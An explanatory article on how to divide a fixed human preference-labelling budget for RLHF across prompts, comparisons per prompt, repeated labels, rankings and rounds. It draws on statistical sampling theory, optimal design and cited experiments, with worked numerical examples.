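# Spending a fixed human feedback budget across prompts, pairs and rounds

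## What a human feedback budget has to pay for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers use it for qualities like helpfulness and tone, which people recognise but can't easily write down as a rule. An annotator reads a prompt (the request or conversation the model has to respond to) and two responses to it, then picks the better one. The two responses make up a comparison, and one annotator's choice between them is a preference label. Labels cost money and take time, so a developer can buy only a limited number and has to decide where to direct the annotators' effort.

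### From preference labels to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the simplest form of RLHF, which has four steps. Annotators rank some of the model's responses. If several annotators ranked the same responses, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any response. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that score highly. Researchers call the language model in this step the policy, meaning a rule for producing responses. Before these four steps, developers usually fine-tune the model on example responses that people wrote, so that it starts out reasonably competent.

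A reward model trained on a small number of human labels can score many more attempts than people have labeled. In an early OpenAI project with GPT-2, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) bought at most 60,000 human labels for a task, then trained the policy on two million attempts scored by the reward model. Mistakes in the reward model can also affect many attempts, so developers add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, where the scores are more trustworthy.

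Getting from verdicts to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward r, and the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The margin is the difference r(A) − r(B). If the margin is 2, annotators pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88% of the time. They pick A 50% of the time when the margin is 0 and about 98% of the time when it is 4.

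Training the reward model means searching for scores that make the annotators' labels likely. Each label adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's verdict. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scored the winner 2 points higher than the loser, and 2.13 if it scored the loser 2 points higher. The penalty depends only on the margin between the two scores. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so a label doesn't show whether the preferred response was good or only less bad than the other. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that both responses can be wrong and the model can still learn from the label.

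Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the reinforcement learning step, with its penalty for drifting, has a known best answer. The ideal policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning that around gives the reward in terms of the policy:

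r(response) = β × log(policy's probability / starting model's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is very hard to compute. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. The developer can then replace the rewards with the policy's own probabilities and train the policy directly on the labels.

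DPO saves computing and engineering work, but it doesn't make labels cheaper. It may also get less training value from each label, because plain DPO learns only from the labelled pairs, while a reward model can score responses to prompts that no annotator has seen.

### Four ways to spend the same effort

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many prompts to use, how many comparisons to collect per prompt, how much care to put into each comparison (annotation depth), and how many rounds to run. Developers can increase annotation depth by asking several people the same question, asking for graded ratings or written reasons, or hiring experts. A round is one cycle of collecting labels and then updating the models.

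A budget of 10,000 labels could cover one comparison on each of 10,000 prompts, five comparisons on each of 2,000 prompts, 2,000 comparisons with five annotators on each, or five rounds of 2,000 labels. More prompts cover more of what users ask for. More comparisons on a prompt give a fuller picture of what makes a good response to it, though there is a good deal of statistical theory on where extra comparisons stop helping. Repeated labels reduce the effect of careless or unlucky verdicts. More rounds keep the data on-policy, meaning that annotators judge responses from the current version of the model. Ziegler and colleagues worried that a reward model trained only on the original model's text may score responses inaccurately once the policy writes differently.

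### Where the effort goes

Somebody has to find or write the prompts. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, annotators wrote the first ones because customers of the older GPT-3 models didn't often submit instructions of the right kind. The team later used customers' prompts, removing near-duplicates and personal details and keeping at most 200 prompts per user, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

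Annotators then have to read the prompt and every response. Ziegler and colleagues showed them four responses at a time so that the effort of understanding the prompt served more than one pair. Annotators also have to judge the responses, although judging is hard to separate from careful reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed people comparing two long answers about a source document, and a comparison took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited lawyers to compare pieces of legal work, and the lawyers needed a median of 1.92 minutes. This doesn't show that lawyers read faster, because each of them saw three drafts in all three possible pairs, so every draft came up twice and was presumably quicker to read the second time.

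Prices vary even more than times. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers about 30 cents per comparison. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on where they had recruited each lawyer. At those rates, a median comparison costs roughly $4 or $32.

A second opinion on the same texts costs nearly as much as the first, since the new annotator has to read everything again. Developers still have good reason to want some repeats, because people often disagree about which text is best. When the researchers on the GPT-2 project picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

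Waiting between rounds is the easiest part of a feedback budget to forget. Ziegler and colleagues at first collected labels continuously while the policy trained. Training had to pause whenever labels fell behind schedule, and by the time the team spotted a poor annotator, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's labels. They came to favour batches: label a batch, train on it, then sample new responses and repeat. Batches also involve waiting, and Lambert describes a smaller vendor contract, at about $500,000, as six weeks of weekly deliveries.

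Generating the responses is usually cheap compared with all this. CH-Wang and colleagues called their spending on language models negligible next to the human time. The absolute cost isn't always tiny. At the price that *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) lists for GPT-5.2 Pro, a premium OpenAI model, a response of 10,000 tokens (word fragments) costs $1.68, several times what a crowdworker charged in 2023 to compare two short responses. But 10,000 tokens is about 7,500 words, which takes a person half an hour to read. The exception would be a model that produces a lot of hidden reasoning before a short answer, because the developer pays for text that no annotator reads.

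### Why "the same budget" is ambiguous

Suppose an annotator ranks four responses instead of comparing two, and her order is b, a, c, d. That ranking contains six pairwise comparisons: b beats a, c and d; a beats c and d; and c beats d. Statisticians call splitting a ranking into pairs "rank-breaking", and *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) works through the same example. If she only picks the best of the four, as the annotators on the GPT-2 project did, her choice gives three pairwise comparisons.

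Ranking four responses gives six comparisons from four readings, but the six are not independent. If an annotator puts b above a and a above c, she has also put b above c. Four responses have only 24 possible orderings, whereas six independent verdicts could come out in 64 ways. Errors in the comparisons are also correlated, because each response appears in three of the six, so misreading one response can spoil half of them.

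In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT team had annotators rank four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together as separate pieces of data, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it memorised its training examples and did worse on new ones. The team fixed this by keeping all the comparisons from one prompt together as a single training item.

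Whether two plans cost the same depends on what one counts. In an invented example, reading a prompt takes one minute, reading each response takes one minute, and deciding takes no time.

| What the two plans have in common | Plan 1: compare two responses | Plan 2: rank four responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 responses read | 600 prompts, 600 comparisons | 300 prompts, 1,800 comparisons |
| 600 comparisons | 600 prompts, 1,200 responses read | 100 prompts, 400 responses read |
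| 600 minutes | 200 prompts, 200 comparisons | 120 prompts, 720 comparisons |

If an experimenter fixes the number of comparisons, the pairs plan gets six times as many prompts and three times as much reading, so it will probably win. If the experimenter fixes minutes instead, the advantage in prompts shrinks to 200 for pairs against 120 for rankings, while rankings supply more than three times as many comparisons, so the result could easily go the other way. If each prompt also came with a document that took ten minutes to read, 600 minutes would cover about 46 prompts with pairs and 40 with rankings, and ranking would look much better.

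CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to mark the passages they disliked in each response, and a language model then rewrote those passages one at a time. Marking passages as well as comparing responses took 455 seconds instead of 419, and by their count it produced 10.4 training pairs on average instead of one, which is more than nine times as fast per pair. They warn against simply counting pairs, and their results support the warning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on all 1,303 stepwise rewrites, human judges rated it only slightly above a version trained on 277 of them, and the difference was well within the margin of error. The judges rated both versions above one trained on ordinary comparisons, so the rewrites were useful, but not mainly because there were more of them.

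### Choosing what to label

Instead of picking comparisons at random, a developer can use active learning, which means choosing which examples to label. The choice usually follows a selection rule, a formula for deciding which prompts or pairs go to annotators. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, treat active learning as a problem of designing experiments under a limited budget. Dueling bandits are a mathematical model in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and uses the result to decide what to try next.

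### What the evidence can and can't show

Theory can show how fast errors shrink as labels accumulate and which part of the budget limits learning, if its assumptions hold. Liu and colleagues describe a textbook setup in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and all annotators share the same preferences. Real reward models are large networks whose features change during training, and Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how good the approximations behind optimal design are in that setting.

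The assumption about people is shaky too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI responses and then explain their choices, but sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. This doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, since people can choose sensibly and then forget the details, but it fits badly with the idea that annotators have a stable reward in their heads. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Buying more labels averages out random slips but does much less to correct a bias that most annotators share.

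Experiments with human annotators avoid some of these assumptions, but they are expensive and therefore mostly small. On one summarization task, Ziegler and colleagues found that the model trained with 60,000 labels beat the model trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which they suspected was due to noise. Training runs vary a lot, and repeating them with fresh human labels is expensive, so a single comparison between two budgets can be misleading.

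Company reports show what well-funded developers chose to do, but rarely what would have happened if they had spent their money differently. Lambert calls collecting human feedback data one of the most opaque parts of the process.

### Simulated annotators

Because people are expensive, many researchers replace them with a simulated annotator, which is a reward model or another AI. The simulated annotators that Dubois and colleagues built in 2023 from GPT-4 and other models cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, against $300 for crowdworkers. They matched the majority verdict of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth person. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), hate-speech labels, which are simpler to produce than comparisons of responses, cost 8.3 cents each from a person and 0.1 cents each from GPT-5.2.

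Agreeing with people isn't enough, though. Dubois and colleagues also tried a single GPT-4 prompt as the annotator. It agreed with people about as well but was far more consistent than they were, and that changed the results. With human labels, optimizing the policy harder against the reward model improved it up to a point and then made it worse. With the single GPT-4 annotator, the policy didn't get worse. Best-of-N, which here meant generating 1,024 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward score, also looked much better than reinforcement learning, whereas with human labels reinforcement learning did better. Dubois and colleagues reproduced the human pattern by using 13 different simulated annotators and flipping a quarter of their labels at random. The simulation then ranked training methods almost exactly as the human experiments did, although only for simple prompts and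 one small model, LLaMA 7B.

The use of simulated annotators matters a lot for budget questions. If a simulated annotator always gives the same answer to the same comparison, an experiment can't find any value in repeated labels. If the simulation draws its labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, the theory's main assumption about labels holds by construction. A simulated annotator also doesn't get tired or spend ten minutes on a long document, so these studies tend to count labels and leave out the reading that a human budget mostly pays for.

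Human and AI labels also differ in bias. A rule of thumb in a Manning textbook chapter is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Ziegler and colleagues found a small early example of this bias. They trained one model against a classifier of positive product reviews and another on 5,000 human choices of the most "positive and happy" text. People preferred the second model's writing 77% of the time.

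## Statistical theory of prompts, comparisons and repeated labels

Statisticians studied how to divide a fixed measurement budget long before anyone trained a language model. To estimate how much dust a factory's workers breathe in, for example, a researcher can measure more workers, measure each worker on more days, or take more samples per day. *Optimizing cost-efficiency in mean exposure assessment* (Mathiassen and Bolin, 2011) presents the standard analysis of such plans. Statisticians call the design nested sampling because samples are grouped within days, and days within workers. Preference labels are grouped within comparisons, and comparisons within prompts, so the same algebra applies.

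### The best split for estimating an average

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people prefer a new model's responses to an old model's. The developer picks n prompts, generates K pairs of responses to each prompt, and collects m preference labels on each pair. The new model does better on some prompts than on others, and a is the variance between prompts. On a single prompt, some of its responses are better than others, and b is the variance between pairs. Annotators also disagree about the same pair, and c is the variance between their labels. If the developer samples at random at every level, the variance of the estimated average is

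variance = a/n + b/(nK) + c/(nKm)

Adding prompts shrinks all three terms, whereas adding labels per pair shrinks only the last one. With 100 prompts, the variance can't fall below a/100, however much the developer spends on each prompt.

Let c1 be the cost of a new prompt, c2 the cost of producing a pair of responses to it, and c3 the cost of one label. Then

cost = n·c1 + nK·c2 + nKm·c3

A developer who spends the whole budget B can afford n = B / (c1 + K·c2 + Km·c3) prompts. Putting that into the variance gives

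variance × B = (c1 + K·c2 + Km·c3) × (a + b/K + c/(Km))

Multiplying out the brackets leaves some constants and three sums, each with one part that rises and one that falls:

- c2·a·K + c1·b/K
- c3·b·m + c2·c/m
- c3·a·Km + c1·c/(Km)

A sum of the form x·t + y/t is smallest when t = √(y/x). The first two sums therefore give

K = √(c1·b / (c2·a)) and m = √(c2·c / (c3·b))

and these values happen to minimise the third sum too. Neither K nor m can be less than 1. If the formula for m gives less than 1, the developer buys one label per pair, and the costs and variances of pairs and labels merge. The best K is then √(c1·(b + c) / ((c2 + c3)·a)).

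It is therefore worth asking for many comparisons per prompt when prompts are expensive and verdicts vary a lot within prompts relative to between them. Clinical trial designers use the same rule to decide how many patients each therapist should treat. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* states the rule using the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of total variance that lies between groups, with (1 − ρ)/ρ in place of b/a.

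The formula for m shows why repeated labels are often poor value. When a language model can produce a new pair for almost nothing, c2 is close to zero, so the formula gives a number far below 1 and m stays at 1. A second label on an old pair then costs about the same as a first label on a new pair. Both average out disagreement between annotators, but the new pair also averages out differences between responses. Repeats make sense when pairs are expensive. If producing a pair costs ten times as much as judging it, perhaps because an expert has to write one of the responses, and b equals c, then m = √10, or about three labels per pair.

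The cost formula slightly underestimates the cost of repeated labels because it counts the cost of reading the prompt only once, no matter how many annotators judge the pair.

### A worked example

In this example, each pair gets one label. A new prompt takes 2 minutes, a labelled comparison takes 4, and the budget is 6,000 minutes. The variance within prompts, including label noise, is 8 times the variance between them. The rule therefore gives K = √(2 × 8 / 4) = 2.

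| Comparisons per prompt | Prompts | Comparisons | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0090a |
| 2 | 600 | 1,200 | 0.0083a |
| 4 | 333 | 1,332 | 0.0090a |
| 8 | 176 | 1,408 | 0.0114a |

Two comparisons per prompt is best, but using one or four raises the variance by only 8%. In general, for a fixed m, doubling or halving the ideal K raises the variance by at most 12.5%. Developers will rarely know the two variances well, but misjudging their ratio by a factor of four changes K by only a factor of two, because the ideal K depends on the square root of that ratio. Larger errors in K matter more, and using eight comparisons per prompt raises the variance by 36%.

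Mathiassen and Bolin tried 225 combinations of costs and variances. In many of them, the best plan was to measure as many people as the budget allowed, once each. The main exceptions came when recruiting a person was expensive compared with arranging another measurement, and people differed little from each other compared with how much each person varied. In those cases, letting unit costs rise or fall with quantity also changed the best plan a lot. The cost per prompt may well rise with quantity, because once a developer has removed near-duplicates, the fifty-thousandth useful prompt is probably harder to find than the hundredth. That would be a reason to use each prompt more.

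A developer can also treat items differently. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) gives each item its own probability of receiving each type of label, and chooses these probabilities to minimise the variance of the final estimate at a given expected cost.

### From an average to a trained model

The nested formula is for estimating an average, so it is only a guide to training a reward model, which has to predict verdicts on prompts and responses that no annotator has seen. Those predictions depend on how much a label on one prompt improves predictions on others, and the formula has no term for that. The variances can also change during training, because once a reward model learns why two prompts differ, the difference no longer counts as noise. Experiments that vary the number of prompts and responses directly are therefore better evidence than any version of the square-root rule.

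Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, get closer to the training problem. They put an upper limit on the gap between the average reward that a developer measures during RLHF and the true average reward of the policy in use. Part of the gap comes from sampling. The developer measures the reward on n prompts with K rollouts each, where a rollout is a response that the policy generates and the reward model scores. This part of the limit is proportional to

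1/√n + 1/√(nK)

If every rollout costs the same and prompts are free, the budget fixes nK. The second term is then constant, and the first grows with K, so K = 1 is best.

Prompts aren't quite free, because the model has to process a prompt before it can generate anything, and it can reuse that work for further rollouts. With this cost included, Tang and colleagues get

K = (cost of processing a prompt / cost of generating a rollout)^(2/3)

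or 1 if the formula gives less. If processing the prompt costs eight times as much as generating a response, K is 4. The power is two-thirds and not one-half because their limit adds up two worst-case errors, whereas the nested formula adds up variances. They also give a version that uses the actual variances between prompts and between rollouts. That version is the square-root rule again, with two levels in place of three.

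All three rules are about computing budgets. A reward model scores the rollouts and no person reads them, so K = 1 does not apply to the number of comparisons annotators should judge per prompt. Tang and colleagues say their analysis gives no explicit rule for the number of preference labels.

Preference labels come in through another part of the gap, which is at most C × √L. L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of prompts and responses that annotators labelled. C is the coverage coefficient, which depends on how far the policy has moved away from those prompts and responses:

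C² = the average, over the labelled distribution, of (probability under the policy / probability under the labelled distribution)²

C is 1 if the policy produces the same mix of responses that annotators saw. Suppose that 10% of the labelled responses were long and 90% short, and that after training 90% of the policy's responses are long. Then C² = 0.1 × 9² + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 8.1, and C is about 2.8. The reward model's error could be almost three times as large on the policy's responses as on its training data.

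If the developer now collects as many new labels as before, all on the current policy's responses, half of all the labelled responses will be long, and C² will drop to 1.64 and C to about 1.3. To lower the limit by the same amount with more labels on the old mix, the developer would have to cut L by a factor of about five. If L fell in proportion to the number of labels, which is optimistic for a large network, that would take five times as many labels in total instead of twice as many. This is a theoretical argument for spending part of the budget on later rounds.

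Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of a coefficient for prompts and a coefficient for responses. New responses to old prompts can't fix a mismatch in the prompts. However, C × √L is only an upper bound, and the real error may be much smaller. Nobody can calculate L from preference labels, because nobody observes the true reward. C is also infinite if the policy produces anything that had no chance of appearing in the labelled data.

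### Rankings against separate pairs

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse the problem of learning a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. With n comparisons, the error in the estimated weights shrinks roughly as √(d/n). They measure this error only in directions where the compared responses differed. For example, if the two responses in every pair had the same length, the labels would contain no information about how much people care about length.

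The number of prompts doesn't appear in this result, so ten comparisons on one prompt are as good as ten on different prompts, as long as the responses differ in equally varied ways. This is reasonable when the same known features matter for every prompt, but too optimistic for a network that has to learn which features matter for medical questions and which for poems.

Estimates that are accurate on average don't guarantee good choices. Zhu and colleagues show that, for any number of comparisons, there is a problem with four options in which picking the option with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average. An option that rarely appeared in the comparisons can get a high estimate by luck. To correct for this, they subtract a margin of error from each estimate before choosing. They see the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model as a rough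 version of this correction.

Zhu and colleagues also study the case where annotators rank several responses. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to exp(r). A developer can fit the reward model by maximizing the probability of the whole ranking, or can split the ranking into pairs and treat them as separate comparisons, as the InstructGPT team did. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge on the right weights, and that fitting the whole ranking gives a smaller variance when there is a lot of data.

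For equally good responses, the Plackett-Luce formula implies that splitting a ranking into pairs raises the variance by about 6% with four responses and about 14% with nine. The InstructGPT team therefore lost little by splitting its rankings.

Developers will care more about how a ranking compares with separate pairs that cost the same. A choice among j equally good responses carries 1 − 1/j units of statistical information, which determines how precise the best estimate can be. Ranking four responses takes a choice among four, then three, then two, which gives 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 1.92 units. A single comparison gives 1/2, so the ranking is worth about 3.8 separate comparisons, although it contains six pairs. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs and is worth about 12 separate comparisons.

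Rankings still provide a lot of information for the reading involved. In the earlier 600-minute example, the 120 rankings of four are as informative as about 460 separate comparisons, while the pairwise plan yields only 200, but the rankings cover 40% fewer prompts. This calculation favors rankings because it ignores the correlated errors that come from misreading a response. Zhu and colleagues keep the number of responses small in their theory because people struggle to compare many things at once. They cite a recommendation of at most seven, and the InstructGPT team used up to nine.

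### Picking the best of N

Annotators can also pick only the best response and leave the rest unranked. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies datasets in which an annotator picks the best of N responses to a prompt and the developer pairs it with one of the others, either a random one or the worst. Each prompt yields one training pair, and when N = 2 this is an ordinary comparison.

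A larger N increases the margins that the reward model learns, because a top response almost always beats many other candidates and a mediocre one almost never does. In the simplest version of the theory, where the loser is an independent sample, if one response beats 90% of what the model produces and another beats 45%, the learned margin between them grows by about log(0.9/0.45) = 0.69 for each extra candidate. Large margins help when labels are few, because the reward model can make sizeable errors and still rank the two responses correctly. But a larger N also means that nearly every pair contains one of the best responses, so the data has few comparisons between middling ones. Pukdee and colleagues call this a loss of connectivity, and it can become exponentially worse as N grows. They conclude that developers should use a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when labels are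 plentiful.

Their experiments partly agree. On synthetic data, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values once there were 8,192 training pairs, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. They also tested real prompts, using the 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate responses and a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to simulate the annotator. There, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, and the smaller N never overtook the larger.

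That is a fourfold saving in labels only if picking the best of 16 counts as one label. A knockout tournament needs N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N responses, because each comparison eliminates one response. Pukdee and colleagues argue that the extra work is modest, but they mistakenly say that a simple tournament needs at most log2 N comparisons, which is the number of stages. With 16 responses, the four stages take 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 comparisons. The plan with N = 16 therefore needs 2,048 × 15 = 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the plan with N = 2. It also keeps only one training pair from each tournament and discards the other verdicts, which a developer could have used for training.

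Reading time is a fairer measure for the larger N, since an annotator could read all 16 responses once and then choose. The plan with N = 16 requires reading 32,768 responses to 2,048 prompts, and the plan with N = 2 requires reading 16,384 responses to 8,192 prompts. The larger N saves time only if obtaining and reading a prompt takes more than about 2.7 times as long as reading a response. That could be true for questions about a long document, or for images, which are easy to choose among even when there are many, as Pukdee and colleagues point out. It usually won't be true for short questions with long answers.

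The theory also assumes that the annotator always identifies the best response. Even the researchers on the GPT-2 project often disagreed about the best of four short texts, so a person choosing among 16 long answers could pick one that is far from the best. A larger N may still be useful with human annotators, but neither the theory nor the experiment shows that it saves their time.

Pukdee and colleagues also suggest changing the mix of responses before anyone judges them, which adds no labelling work. The margin between two responses grows faster when more of the candidates fall between them in quality. With N fixed at 4, making low-scoring responses more common in a safety dataset improved the reward model's accuracy, while making high-scoring responses more common reduced it substantially.

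### Relabelling the same item

Research on crowdsourcing gives a more favourable picture of repeated labels than the nested rule does. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, assume that each item has a true label and that each annotator gets it right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority vote of three is then right with probability

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

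A majority vote of three labels raises accuracy from 0.7 to 0.78, or from 0.9 to 0.97. If annotators are guessing, with an accuracy of 0.5, extra votes don't help. The gain per extra label is largest for moderately noisy annotators and shrinks with each further vote.

Whether repeated labels are worth the money depends on the cost of a new item. If an unlabelled item costs three times as much as a label, an item with one label costs 4 units and an item with five labels costs 8. A fixed budget then buys half as many items with five labels each as with one, whereas it would buy a fifth as many if unlabelled items were free. Sheng and colleagues simulated the case where an unlabelled item costs three times as much as a label on 12 classification datasets with p = 0.6. Majority voting over five labels beat single labels on 11 and tied on the other.

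Relabelling sometimes helped more than adding new items, even when new items were free. On a mushroom dataset with p = 0.6 and 100 items already labelled, relabelling those items helped more than adding new ones. With p = 0.8 and 50 items, new items helped more. This is because new items are more useful while accuracy is still rising steeply with the number of items, but cleaner labels can be more useful once the learning curve flattens.

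For comparisons of model responses, a new item means a prompt and a freshly generated pair, which usually costs little next to the label. Most RLHF budgets are therefore closer to the case where items are free. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved an error bound for that case with a method that estimates each annotator's reliability from how often they disagree with the trained model. Under this bound, one label per item is best when annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time, although in their image-classification experiments it was also best at much lower accuracies. Annotators of model responses probably fall below the threshold, since the 66% agreement with the majority in the AlpacaFarm data is what we would expect if each annotator were right about 74% of the time. The bound therefore doesn't establish whether one label per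 item is best for preference labels.

Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they gave all annotators the same accuracy and all items the same difficulty, that they added the noise artificially, and that they expected real annotators to make correlated errors. Preference labels have a further problem because many comparisons have no true answer. If two responses are equally good, annotators split evenly, and more votes can't reveal a correct answer.

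Selective relabelling sends extra labels to the items whose labels are most uncertain. In simulations by Sheng and colleagues, it worked better than spreading the extra labels evenly. With preference labels, however, the pairs that stay uncertain longest are near-ties, so selective relabelling could spend much of the budget on pairs where it hardly matters which response wins.

A developer who collects several labels per pair has to decide whether to keep them all or only the majority label. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares the two options in a logistic model, which has the same form as Bradley-Terry with a linear reward. When the model is correct, the variance falls as 1/m if all m labels are kept, but only as about 1/√m with majority voting.

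Majority voting also makes the model overconfident. If 70% of people prefer response A, a vote of nine people will go to A about 90% of the time. A reward model trained on such votes learns a margin of 2.2 where the true margin is 0.85. But voting is more robust to a wrong model of how people produce their labels. In that case, extra labels eventually stop improving the estimator that uses them all, while majority voting keeps improving at the slower rate.

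These rates also matter for how to spend a fixed number of labels when new pairs are free. If the model is correct and the developer keeps every label, it makes no difference whether the labels go to old pairs or new ones. This is consistent with the nested rule, because the logistic model assumes that known features explain everything about a pair except the annotators' noise, which leaves no variance between pairs to average out. In the other cases that Cheng and colleagues consider, repeats do worse than new pairs. With majority voting, nine labels per pair would give roughly three times the variance of the same total number of labels on separate pairs.

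## Optimal design theory for choosing pairs

Some pairs are much more informative than others, although the calculations so far have mostly treated new pairs as equally informative. A developer can often estimate how informative a pair will be before paying anyone to judge it. Optimal design is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing which measurements to take on a fixed budget.

### What one comparison teaches

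Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The developer wants to learn the weights. Let z be the list of differences between the two responses, one for each feature, and let p be the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. The Fisher information, which measures how much a label on this pair narrows down the weights, is

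p(1 − p) × zzᵀ

Here zzᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the difference in feature i times the difference in feature j. Information from separate labels adds up, and with enough labels the inverse of the total approximates the variance of the estimated weights. With a single feature, each label adds p(1 − p)z², and the variance is approximately one divided by the sum.

Near ties are not always the best pairs to label, because the score depends on z² as well as p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is largest for a tie, where nobody can predict the verdict. If z is 1, a tie scores 0.25, while a pair on which 90% of annotators agree scores 0.09. But if the responses in the lopsided pair differ by 2 in that feature instead of 1, and other differences between them keep p at 0.9, the pair's score rises to 0.36.

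When two responses differ in only one feature, a bigger difference also makes annotators more likely to agree. The information about that feature's weight then peaks at a margin of about 2.4, where 92% of annotators agree. Two nearly identical responses split annotators almost evenly, but the label provides almost no information because z is close to zero. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) notes that comparing two excellent, similar responses reveals little about the reward, and that comparing one of them with a quite different response reveals more.

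A developer can compute z before buying any labels, but p depends on the unknown weights. Some methods leave out p(1 − p) and use zzᵀ alone. This does little harm when margins are small. Scheid and colleagues assume that no margin exceeds 2, which keeps p(1 − p) between 0.105 and 0.25. But if 99% of annotators agree on a pair, zzᵀ overstates that pair's value 25-fold relative to a pair on which they split evenly.

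### Shrinking uncertainty everywhere

The total information is a table, so the developer has to reduce it to a single number to optimise. A D-optimal design minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights, while a G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any pair's estimated margin. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria lead to the same allocation in ordinary linear regression.

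*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha et al., 2024) extends the theorem to annotators who rate or rank a list of responses to a prompt. It also shows that, however many lists are in the pool, some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 of them, where d is the number of features. With 128 features, that is 8,256 lists. The paper's method, Dope, computes the probability of choosing each list before any labels arrive and never revises it. For ratings, its worst prediction error shrinks in proportion to d²/n, where n is the number of lists that annotators judge. In an example constructed in the paper with L lists, the same argument gives dL/n for uniform sampling, which is larger when L exceeds d.

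A simplified version of their example shows where the gain comes from. A pool has 1,000 prompts with one pair of responses each. In 999 of the pairs, the responses differ by 1 in the first feature only. In the last pair, they differ by 1 in the second feature only. The developer can buy 1,000 labels, including repeated labels on the same pair. Because every pair is close to a tie, the variance of a pair's estimated margin is 4 divided by the number of labels on that kind of pair.

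| Plan | Labels on ordinary pairs | Labels on the odd pair | Variance, ordinary pair | Variance, odd pair | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 999 | 1 | 0.0040 | 4.0 | 0.0080 |
| D- or G-optimal | 500 | 500 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |
| Lowest average variance | 969 | 31 | 0.0041 | 0.13 | 0.0043 |

The formula is only approximate for a single label. The D-optimal design cuts the worst variance by a factor of 500, but the average variance stays the same because the ordinary pairs get half as many labels. To minimise the average, the developer would divide the labels in proportion to the square root of how common each kind of pair is, which gives the odd pair about 3%.

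Spending half the budget to ask 500 people about one pair is reasonable if a mistake there would be a disaster, as it could be for a question about a dangerous drug interaction. It makes little sense for most prompts.

Scheid and colleagues apply optimal design to choosing pairs of responses. After T labels, the developer picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. The regret is how far that response falls short of the best available one, on the worst prompt. Their design, ODPO, keeps the expected regret to the order of d/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can guarantee a better rate. Halving the regret therefore takes about four times as many labels.

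The upper and lower bounds have the same rate, but the constant in the upper bound is about 18,000 times the one in the lower bound. With 128 features, a developer would have to buy more than 50 million labels before the upper bound fell below the largest possible regret. Scheid and colleagues ran no experiments, so their work is useful for deciding which pairs to label but not how many labels to buy.

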